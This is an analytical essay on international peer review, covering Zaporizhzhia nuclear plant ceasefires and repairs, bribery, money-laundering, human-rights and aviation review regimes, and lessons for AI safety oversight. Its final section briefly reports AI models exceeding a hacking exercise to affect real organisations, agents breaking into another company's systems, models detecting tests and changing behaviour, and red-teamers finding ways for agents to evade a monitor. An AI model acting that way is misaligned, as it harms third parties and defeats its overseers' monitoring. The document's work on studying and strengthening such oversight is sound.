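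Like Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine's three operating plants had resident IAEA teams and frequent air raid alarms, but their safety systems were fully functional and Ukrainian inspectors still worked on site. Many of the problems at Zaporizhzhia therefore seem to come from the occupation and the nearby front line, and an IAEA team could not make up for them.

### How one repair happened

On 23 September 2025 Zaporizhzhia lost its main power line, the only one still working, to damage in Russian-controlled territory. The backup line, which ran through Ukrainian-held territory, had been out since 7 May. Khomenko and Frolova report in *Russia and Ukraine Halt Fire Near Europe's Largest Nuclear Power Plant* that the IAEA proposed a 1.5-kilometre ceasefire zone for repairs to the main line, followed by a similar zone on the Ukrainian side for the backup.

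The two sides explained the delay differently. Khomenko and Frolova, who write for a Ukrainian outlet, report that the agency had hoped to start on 11 October but that only Ukraine gave its security guarantees on time. According to NEI Magazine's *Power restored to ZNPP*, Russia's Foreign Ministry stressed that Ukraine had given the necessary guarantees, after "long and difficult consultations". The ceasefire was in place by 18 October.

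Specialists cleared mines, and technicians then replaced broken cables, insulators and a damaged tower arm while the IAEA team watched. On 23 October Ukraine's grid operator switched on the line, and the plant's switchyard had full power two minutes later. The plant had run on diesel generators for 30 days.

Some reconnections did not need the IAEA. The plant and the Ukrainian grid operator still communicate directly about power, and they ended the loss of 4 July 2025 in about four hours. There were 28 losses and nine ceasefires, so at least 19 losses must have ended without a ceasefire.

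A ceasefire was probably needed when technicians had to work at the front line. The backup line stayed broken for more than five months before the first ceasefire, even though the plant had only one other line. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's backup power line restored* reports that technicians had to clear mines before they could reconnect it, about two weeks after the main line. The total loss of power in September also made the repairs more urgent, so the ceasefire may not be the only reason they were done. Another mediator might have arranged a ceasefire but, unlike the IAEA, would have had no staff at the plant to check that the work went as agreed.

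Later repairs suggest that the arrangement became faster with practice. All but the last of these repairs in the table restored power under an IAEA ceasefire.

| Line | Out of service | Duration | Did the plant have another line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | May to November 2025 | Six months | Yes, except from 23 September to 23 October |
| Main | September to October 2025 | 30 days | No |
| Backup | February to March 2026 | 23 days | Yes |
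| Backup | August to September 2026 | 18 days | No |
| Backup | November to December 2026 | 10 days | No |
| Main | Since 24 March 2026 | More than eight months | Yes, except when the backup also failed |

The damage differed each time, so the shorter outages are only suggestive. The last row also shows that a successful ceasefire can achieve little. After months of negotiation, technicians repaired the main line in June 2026, but it still could not carry power because a substation 100 kilometres away had been out of order since May, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026).

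The September 2026 ceasefire may have mattered most. At the start of the month, Grossi warned that the plant could lose all power, including from its generators, within about ten days unless more diesel arrived or a line reopened. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026), the plant's operators say they had enough fuel but could not replenish it because of shelling on the access roads. Ukrainian technicians finished the repair on 7 September, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). If Grossi's estimate was right, the plant had only a few days of fuel left by then.

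### Why there has been no major release

The main reason is probably that the reactors have produced no electricity since 2022. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor stops, but the amount falls with time. A common approximation gives it as a fraction of full power:

0.062 × (*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2)

*T* is how long the reactor ran and *t* is how long ago it stopped, both in seconds. After three years of operation, the fraction is about 1 percent one hour after shutdown and 0.016 percent four years later. In a reactor of Zaporizhzhia's type, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, the heat falls from 31 megawatts to about half a megawatt.

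At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami struck within an hour of shutdown, when the fuel was still near the higher figure. At Zaporizhzhia in November 2026, staff could switch off all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors and restart them only occasionally. This gives them much longer to respond, but the danger remains. *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (Davenport, 2025) reports a 2025 IAEA warning that the fuel could still melt if the generators failed and power did not return quickly.

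The staff deserve much of the remaining credit. They have kept the generators working and saved fuel by turning off the heating and running only two generators. After the dam's destruction, the plant added 11 wells, which have supplied enough water to cool the shut-down reactors. Staff did this while living near the front line. In July 2026, the IAEA condemned the reported killing of the chief engineer (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026).

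Both governments also have their own reasons to prevent an accident. A radioactive release could contaminate land that each of them claims, and Russia wants to use the plant. In 2025 a Russian official held a meeting there about plans to generate electricity again, according to the environmental group Bellona. These reasons help explain why both sides accepted the ceasefires, but they did not stop the fighting that made the ceasefires necessary.

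Luck is harder to rule out as the reason the plant avoided a release. If each of the 28 power losses had carried a 2 percent chance of a release, the plant would have had a 57 percent chance of avoiding one (0.98²⁸). Statistically, 28 losses without a release only rule out an average risk above about 10 percent per loss. At Chernobyl, drones came within 100 metres of a spent fuel store in November 2026.

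The ceasefires could have made a real difference without being the main reason. Suppose the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a complete blackout on each day it relies on generators, and that the outages of 30, 18 and 10 days would have lasted twice as long without ceasefires. The ceasefires would then have prevented 58 more days on generators, which would have carried about a 6 percent chance of a blackout (1 − 0.999⁵⁸). They would have reduced the chance of a release by less, because the cooler fuel gives staff time to restore power.

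### The dispute at the 2026 review meeting

The war also created a problem for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because each party is supposed to report on its own plants. At the April 2026 meeting, one party told the others that it could only partially fulfil its safety obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The parties' summary report does not name the country, but it was clearly Ukraine.

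According to the UK government, Russia claimed jurisdiction over Zaporizhzhia and tried to report on it. The UK replied that only Ukraine could report on the plant under Article 4 of the Convention, and that a report from a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant would undermine the whole review. It asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting.

The parties' joint summary report described the occupation of a nuclear plant without naming the occupier. A footnote states that some parties made "disagreeing statements" about reporting on the plant, and refers readers to a separate report by the meeting's president. Grossi had asked delegates to take geopolitical disputes to other forums and keep the review technical. The omission is a drawback of this approach, but the argument for the approach is similar to the one for keeping Russian operators in WANO, which is that safety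 information can still reach everyone.

The treaty had no sanctions, so the parties could do little more. Some were voluntarily helping to keep the affected plants safe. Others had strengthened their own emergency plans in case the war caused a radioactive release.

### Whether this is a success for soft mechanisms

Supporters can point to the nine ceasefires, which both armies accepted without any threat of punishment from the IAEA. *UK statement on Ukraine to IAEA Board of Governors* (Farrey, 2026) called the presence of the agency's staff "indispensable in reducing risks". The UK supports Ukraine, but Russia has also kept agreeing to the agency's proposals, which suggests that it finds them useful.

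Critics can point out that power losses have become more frequent, and that in September 2026 Denmark's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) described an "ongoing erosion of nuclear safety" at the plant. The Seven Pillars have not prevented attacks on the grid. In January 2026 the Dutch ambassador called such attacks a direct violation of the pillars, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Discusses Nuclear Safety in Ukraine*, but the IAEA cannot penalize violations.

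The war might have done more damage without the IAEA, so the decline does not prove that the agency failed. There is good evidence that its staff provided information nobody else could, and fairly good evidence that they shortened some dangerous power cuts. Neither finding is much help in judging ordinary peer review, such as an OSART mission, in which a team visits for three weeks and advises a manager who can act on its recommendations. At Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, the IAEA was useful because its staff stayed for years and both armies were willing to negotiate through it.

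## What peer review has changed in other international regimes

Governments also review one another's work on bribery, money laundering, human rights and aviation safety. Researchers have more cases to study in these fields than in nuclear safety, and they can count bribes and new laws more easily than accidents prevented.

### How a review could change what a state does

In *On Compliance* (1993), the classic account of treaties without penalties, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep their agreements. When states fail, it is often because a rule is unclear, they lack money or expertise, or reform takes time. Discussion and technical help can deal with these problems better than punishment, so on this account peer review works mainly through learning. Critics replied, as described earlier, that compliance may be high only because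 most treaties require little.

In other accounts, peer review works through pressure. Officials may not want to look bad in front of foreign colleagues. A critical report can help reformers at home, such as a campaign group or an agency that wants more staff. Banks may avoid a country with poor results, and other governments may threaten penalties.

If countries improve simply by learning from peer review, a confidential review should work about as well as a published one, and the countries with the least expertise should improve most. If pressure also matters, the improvement should depend on who reads the report and what those readers can do about it.

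Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen surveyed and interviewed participants in five international peer reviews for *Fears of Peers?* (2019). They found that pressure from peers and the public depended on the design of the review and on whether participants accepted such pressure as proper, not on the subject under review. Jongen's *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (2021) sets out a framework for distinguishing the ways reviews can lead states to comply. But officials can feel pressure without changing anything, so studies that measure behaviour are better evidence of what peer review changes.

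### Bribery

The Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires its 46 parties to punish their own companies for bribing officials abroad. The parties review one another in phases. In Phase 1 they checked the wording of each country's laws, and in Phase 2 they checked whether the country was applying them. In Phase 3, which began in 2010, they looked at enforcement and at how governments had handled particular companies. No country can block the report on itself. In the report on Australia, reviewers complained that 28 referrals to the police had led to only one prosecution.

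*Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) tested whether Phase 3 changed what companies did, using surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam from 2010 to 2016. Few managers will admit to bribery, so the survey used a list experiment. A random half of the firms saw a list of three harmless ways to speed up business registration, and the other half saw the same list plus paying an "informal charge". Each firm reported only how many it had done. The averages were 1.629 and 1.882, and the difference of 0.253 implies that about 25 percent of firms had paid a bribe.

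Jensen and Malesky then used difference-in-differences, the method that economists applied to American reactor sales. Among firms from countries in the Convention, about 30 percent of those that entered Vietnam before Phase 3 paid bribes, compared with 23 percent of those that entered later. Among other foreign firms, the share rose from about 22 to 27 percent. The rate for firms from Convention countries therefore fell by 12 percentage points relative to the rate for other foreign firms. After adjusting for industry, firm size and similar factors, the estimated relative fall was 19.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 34.

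About three-quarters of that effect comes from the rise in bribery among firms from countries outside the Convention. Bribery among firms from member countries fell by only about 5 points. Jensen and Malesky assume that, without Phase 3, it would have risen as it did among the outside firms.

Their results also depended on what the home government did. The coefficients imply that bribery fell by about 8 points where the government had recently investigated or punished at least one company for foreign bribery, and stayed level where it had not. Jensen and Malesky argue that concern for reputation kept bribery from rising among the second group of firms while their competitors bribed more. The estimate for that group is too imprecise to rule out chance, but a narrower comparison supports it. Japanese and South Korean firms improved by 21 points relative to firms from Taiwan and Singapore, although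 neither Japan nor South Korea was actively enforcing its law.

The two groups compete for the same business, which weakens the comparison. If firms from member countries stop bribing, their rivals may bribe more to take their place. In that case, the rivals' behavior no longer shows what would have happened without the review. Crippa, Malesky and Picci examined this in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (2026), using worldwide data for 2000 to 2019. They counted only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country, so that a government would not look more corrupt for policing its own firms more strictly.

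Six years after a country's Phase 3 review, the annual number of bribery cases involving its firms had fallen by about one relative to firms from unreviewed countries. Reviewed countries had averaged only 0.74 cases a year beforehand, so part of this change must be a rise among firms from unreviewed countries. The estimates suggest that bribery really fell in markets where the two groups hardly competed. Where they competed most, the rise among firms from unreviewed countries was nearly twice the fall among firms from reviewed ones, assuming that firms from reviewed countries cut back equally in every market.

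Crippa and colleagues found no such shift after Phase 2. The treaty and most of the countries were the same, so the comparison is useful evidence about review design. The reviews had an effect once they examined enforcement and named cases, though by then the parties were also prosecuting far more companies. They brought 259 cases from 2005 to 2009 and 641 from 2010 to 2014.

### Money laundering

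The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not binding. About once a decade, foreign assessors visit a country, grade its laws and how well they work, and publish the results. Three years later they check its progress. FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Those on the "grey list" are working with FATF to correct "strategic deficiencies", according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

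The lists seem to have changed laws quickly. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) argues that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, which made ignoring the recommendations costly. Morse reported in a talk on her later book that almost all listed countries had a strong law against terrorist financing within 60 months, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted ones. Selection cannot easily explain this, because FATF lists countries with weak rules. In 2009, none of the countries it went on to list had such a law, while about 20 percent of the others did. But FATF takes countries off the list for making the changes it asks for, so new laws are the result most likely to appear.

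Researchers disagree about whether banks punish listed countries. Morse's statistical model linked listing to a fall of about 14 percent in cross-border bank liabilities, but missing data left only ten listed countries in the model. A later analysis covered all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed. It found a fall of less than 3 percent, which could be due to chance, and no drop in foreign investment or World Bank aid. Governments may therefore be reacting to a penalty that they expect but that seldom arrives, in which case the threat works only as long as they believe in it.

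Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, studied the reviews themselves. FATF sets the order of its evaluations at the start of each round, mainly by when it last reviewed each country. The timing of a review is therefore nearly independent of what is happening in the country at that moment, so researchers can compare countries under review with those still waiting. Researchers could run the same test with the dates of OSART missions, but they would have more reason to worry that hosts had chosen the timing.

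The study found that more than 85 percent of the improvement in compliance came during the three-year assessment period and less than 15 percent during the roughly seven years between assessments. Countries therefore improved at least 13 times as fast during assessments. Part of this difference may come from the grading, because FATF revises its standards before each round, which could hide progress made since the last one.

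The effect on crime is less clear. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31 percent in reviewed countries relative to the others, which probably reflects better policing. But Fracassi and colleagues found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over four years. They caution that the crime data are poor and that four years may be too short. The reviews also had unintended economic effects, with trade falling by 3.7 percent and foreign direct investment rising by 8.1 percent.

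Many countries also have laws that they rarely use. Nearly 70 percent of the jurisdictions that FATF assessed had major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. Counting only new laws would make these same countries look successful.

### Human rights

The UN Convention against Torture is closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because both rely on governments to report on themselves. A committee of ten independent experts questions each government in public and publishes its conclusions, but cannot impose penalties. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) used original data on these reports and found that the process influenced how widespread torture was. It attributes the effect to domestic politics, because campaign groups submit rival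 reports, newspapers cover the hearings, and legislators take up the criticism.

This is encouraging for self-reporting, but the evidence is weaker than it is for money laundering, because governments decide whether and when to report. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that reporting depends heavily on what neighbouring countries do and on the government's institutional capacity and commitment to human rights. That commitment may lead a government both to report more and to torture less. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* makes a similar point about joining the treaty, and models ratification and compliance as a single decision. Better reporting can also make a country's record look worse, as it can with near misses at reactors.

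In the Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, all UN member states review one another's entire human rights records. In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that states criticized their strategic partners less harshly, but that governments were more likely to accept criticism when it came from a partner. The study did not measure whether governments kept their promises to carry out the recommendations they accepted.

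The finding about partners complicates the earlier worry about WANO reviewers from countries that depend on Rosatom, because a Russian plant may take their criticism more seriously than criticism from other reviewers.

### Aviation safety

Aviation is the closest match to nuclear power in subject matter, since it also involves rare accidents and national regulators of uneven quality. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how its member states oversee aviation safety. The audits are mandatory, and ICAO publishes scores. It can also announce a "significant safety concern" when a state leaves a serious weakness uncorrected.

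ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national authorities can restrict flights in response to its warnings. In 2015 it issued a safety warning about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Thailand's rating after its own assessment. Thailand replaced its regulator that October and began rechecking its airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

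The order of events makes it very likely that outside pressure changed Thai practice. It does not show how much of the change came from the audit and how much from the restrictions that followed, and Thailand alone has too few air accidents to show whether flying became safer. Comparing accident rates with audit scores across countries would not settle the matter, because richer countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft.

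### Five features compared

The table compares these regimes with the nuclear mechanisms.

| Regime | Compulsory? | Results published? | Repeated follow-up? | Consequences | Reviewers | Best evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD anti-bribery | Yes, for parties | Yes | Yes | Public criticism; home prosecution of companies | Other governments | Less bribery than among rivals |
| FATF | In practice, for almost all countries | Yes | Yes, after three years or sooner | Public listing; feared loss of business | Officials and experts from elsewhere | New laws; more laundering detected |
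| Convention against Torture | Yes, for parties, but some do not report | Yes | Yes | Public criticism | Independent experts | Less widespread torture, with selection a concern |
| Universal Periodic Review | In practice, for all UN members | Yes | Yes | Public criticism | Other governments | Promises to act |
| ICAO audits | Yes | Scores and serious concerns | Yes | Flight restrictions by other authorities | ICAO auditors | Traced cases |
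| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Yes, for parties, but some do not report | National reports, but not findings by country | Yes, every three years | None | Other governments | Mostly officials' praise |
| IRRS | Only in the EU, which requires a review every ten years | Often | If the host agrees | None | Foreign regulators | Findings closed; a few traced cases |
| OSART | No | Often | If the host agrees | None | IAEA staff and foreign experts | Findings resolved |
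| WANO | In practice, for all operators | No | Yes | Closer monitoring | Other operators' staff | Improvement with several possible causes |

Publication and follow-up are associated with measured change, but they are not enough by themselves, since the Universal Periodic Review has both and has mainly produced promises. Change is more closely associated with consequences for a bad result. In bribery, money laundering and aviation, someone outside the review can impose those consequences. Torture reporting is the exception, since the pressure there seems to come from inside the country.

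Reviewers' formal independence matters less than one might expect. Government officials carry out the anti-bribery reviews, which have some of the best evidence behind them. Such officials can apparently still be blunt when the country under review cannot veto the text.

These patterns are only correlations. Nine regimes are too few to separate the effects of five features, especially when the features tend to occur together. Governments may also accept strict reviews only in fields where they already want change. Comparisons within a single regime are more convincing, such as those between Phases 2 and 3 of the anti-bribery reviews, or between FATF's assessment years and the years in between.

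### How close nuclear safety comes

The features associated with success, mandatory participation and on-site inspection, are split between the nuclear mechanisms. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety must take part in its reviews, but the reviews don't include plant inspections. Mission teams do inspect plants, but only when a state invites them. In this respect the Convention resembles the first two phases of the anti-bribery reviews, and the missions resemble a voluntary version of the third.

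The European Union comes closest to combining them. A 2014 amendment to its nuclear safety directive requires member states to hold a joint peer review of a technical subject at least every six years. The first covered the ageing of reactors and the second fire protection. Countries follow a common timetable, and the findings are public. Because EU law requires these reviews, any success would be weak evidence that voluntary ones work.

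Nuclear safety also differs from bribery in ways that should help peer review work. Plant owners have their own reasons to follow advice that is cheap to carry out, as noted earlier. Making a plant safer in one country also gives plants elsewhere no reason to become more dangerous, whereas bribery shifted to rival firms. Evidence from other regimes suggests that advice to make expensive repairs needs the backing of someone with power, which it had in the case of Bulgaria's oldest reactors.

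FATF's timetable would be the easiest feature to borrow. If the IAEA and its members agreed on mission dates years in advance, states would find it harder to delay a mission until they were confident of doing well, as Japan did with its follow-up. Plants could still refuse a mission, but the refusal would be visible.

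## Using nuclear peer review as a model for international AI safety cooperation

People who design international institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed ideas from aviation, climate science and finance, but they cite the IAEA particularly often. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the agency, and Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the American nuclear regulator, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

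### What "an IAEA for AI" could mean

The phrase can mean two very different things because the IAEA has two jobs. One is to check that countries are not secretly building nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without such weapons must let IAEA inspectors verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency's other job is to promote nuclear safety, but states can refuse its safety missions and ignore its advice.

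Many proposals for an international AI agency merge safety review with weapons inspection. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil 2024) lists both safety standards and inspections as functions that such an agency might copy. But its evidence on how well the model works comes from weapons control, specifically the IAEA's dealings with Iran and the chemical weapons inspectorate's dealings with Syria and Russia. These cases show that a powerful state can obstruct enforcement, but they provide little evidence on whether foreign experts can help a willing host find its own mistakes.

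Some of the most ambitious proposals would create binding powers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would monitor countries' rules for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this is feasible because only five to ten companies would need monitoring, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms each. He accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers no longer needed such large concentrations of chips. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would let a network of government AI institutes pause a model's development.

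Cha (2024), in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, starts from the IAEA's safety work instead. According to Hatz, Cha thinks some of its functions are worth copying but warns that software, which spreads and changes quickly, is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

### Which objections apply to peer review

Sceptics also tend to base their arguments on weapons control. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that inspectors can detect tiny traces of uranium or plutonium, while software leaves no such traces. This is a serious objection to a system meant to catch secret projects, but it matters much less for an invited review, in which the host opens its own records. Afina and Lewis would prefer audits and staged releases, like those for new medicines, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate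 change.

They also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. Evidence that models can do unintended harm has grown since then. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

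Other objections in Hatz's review also apply to peer review. AI changes faster than institutions can respond, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The review includes a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China (Ding, 2024), which identified technological complexity and mutual trust as key factors. For complex technologies, the two sides had to work closely together, and each risked exposing sensitive information. AI developers have the same problem with their commercial rivals.

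### What exists in late 2026

Governments have begun to build a review system. Belfield listed ten countries and the European Union's AI Office as members of the international network of AI institutes in 2024. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes joint tests of advanced models as part of this cooperation. But the report, written for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the UN, and China has proposed a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, may therefore end up supporting different forums.

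Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the US announced a channel for AI incidents. The two countries can use such a channel to warn each other, but not to examine each other's safety work.

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD publishes companies' reports on how they apply it. These reports resemble national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but there is no meeting where others question them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, which is the closest the industry has come to WANO's peer reviews.

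The nearest equivalent of a review mission is a pilot assessment by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR isn't a peer in the nuclear sense, because it doesn't build AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how it worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies act against their developers' wishes.

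METR has reviewed Anthropic most often. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of another risk report, an early form of follow-up. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on AI speeding up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. For an updated review, Anthropic gave METR more unpublished evidence, including the survey questions.

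Two reviews in autumn 2026 show how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but redacted none of it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

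On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) wrote that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

METR's November assessment was more in-depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for about eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. That is roughly 140 person-days, compared with 180 for a team of 12 spending three weeks at a nuclear plant. But METR studied only how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

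In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

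The influence of AI reviews is as hard to trace as that of nuclear reviews. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced this decision. But the company said it was relying on what it expected from future models, and outsiders cannot tell when it made the decision.

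Readers of METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), could not check much of its evidence. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted material. A published IRRS report does not tell readers which of its conclusions, if any, depend on withheld material.

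All these reviews require the company's consent. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law will not be able to put off an audit until they expect a good result.

### Whether the conditions for peer review exist

AI mostly lacks **agreed standards**. A nuclear reviewer can compare a plant with published requirements, but METR had to judge Anthropic against a threshold that the company had written for itself. Researchers also disagree about which models need oversight. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, a ten-thousandfold range. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled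 methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Standards for security are further along. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which reviewers could use today to rate how well a company protects its models from theft.

**Measurable practice.** AI partly meets this condition. Reviewers can check whether a company monitors its AI agents and whether the monitoring works. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system. They found several ways for an agent to evade it and learned that, when they began, it did not cover reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI later said that it monitored all such training for its most capable models. OpenAI may have planned the change anyway, but reviewers can check whether the monitoring is now in place.

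The models themselves are harder to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model may not reveal how it acts at other times. Pumps and valves in a nuclear plant do not change how they work when they are being tested. Scholefield and colleagues add that small changes in a test's wording can significantly alter the results. The UK institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

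The condition of **slow change** is clearly missing for AI. A reactor's basic design stays the same for decades, so an OSART team that returns after 18 months finds much the same plant. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. At twice the rate, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. The lower and higher figures would make that about two years or four and a half. Even METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July came out 16 weeks later.

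**Few secrets between rivals.** Frontier AI does not meet this condition either. Most nuclear operators sell electricity in separate markets, so a visiting engineer from abroad is rarely a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide, and details of how one company trains its models could help all the others. Anthropic's redactions show how much this competition limits publication. It also makes it hard to copy WANO's practice of using other operators' staff as reviewers, except on subjects such as security, where companies gain little from each other's secrets.

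INPO's influence depends partly on a national regulator that can close a plant. AI has similar regulatory backing in only some places. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the largest models, and Illinois will have audits. The UK institute tests models but doesn't license them. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies only pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic.

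**The evidence is mixed on whether one AI developer's accident harms the others.** In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so one developer's failure has already harmed another company. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training to improve safety after a wave of incidents. But a developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident, and AI companies have no common insurer like NEIL to make all of them pay. Organisations that depend on several developers may have a stronger interest in good peer review. Anthropic says it is in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating its models or safety practices.

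### A review of one developer

Suppose an international team reviews a developer whose AI agents write much of its code. The team wants to know whether the company would notice and stop an agent that acted against its instructions. The table sets out the main choices.

| Step | Choice | What the nuclear record suggests | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everything at once, or one hazard in depth | Japan's 2007 review covered 12 topics in six days and did not discuss floods; EU reviews take one technical subject at a time | Incidents occur in areas no team has examined |
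| Access | The company's report, or its staff and systems | Japan's 2007 team relied mainly on presentations; OSART teams spend more than half their review time watching work | Teams find only what the company had already listed |
| Reviewers | Rivals, officials or independent specialists | WANO's reviewers know the work but report in confidence; IRRS teams of foreign officials often publish | Findings get milder as reviewers come to depend on the company |
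| Grading | Count findings closed, or weight them by risk | The 95 percent rate for plants included unfinished work and minor faults | Almost every finding is closed but similar incidents continue |
| Follow-up | When the host is ready, or on a fixed date | Japan postponed its follow-up until it could show more progress | The company releases a new model before the team returns |
| Publication | Confidential, or public with redactions | INPO's secret scores are hard to check; IRRS reports can be critical in public | Conclusions rest increasingly on evidence readers cannot see |
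| Refusal | No consequence, publicity or a legal penalty | Bulgaria closed its oldest reactors only when EU membership depended on it | Only companies that expect good results take part |

The team should review this one hazard and a topic that the company did not choose. It should have access to the monitoring records, interview staff in private, and try to get a test agent past the monitor.

Government institutes could supply most of the reviewers, with independent specialists to fill the gaps. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company. Free services could also create a conflict of interest. METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and computing credits. It took no payment for the November assessment, but a reviewer that needs a company's goodwill for future access may still hesitate to criticise that company.

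For each serious finding, the team and the company would agree on a test that the repair must pass. If the monitor missed a certain kind of misconduct, the follow-up team would try 20 new versions of it. Even if the monitor caught all 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent, because a monitor with that failure rate would still catch all 20 about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The report should include the number of attempts as well as the grade.

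The follow-up should take place after six months, or before the company releases a substantially more capable model if that comes sooner. This would not require a large staff. If 12 people spent three weeks on each review and three of them returned for a one-week follow-up, the two visits would take 195 person-days. Reviewing ten companies twice a year would then take 3,900 person-days, or about 18 full-time reviewers working 220 days each.

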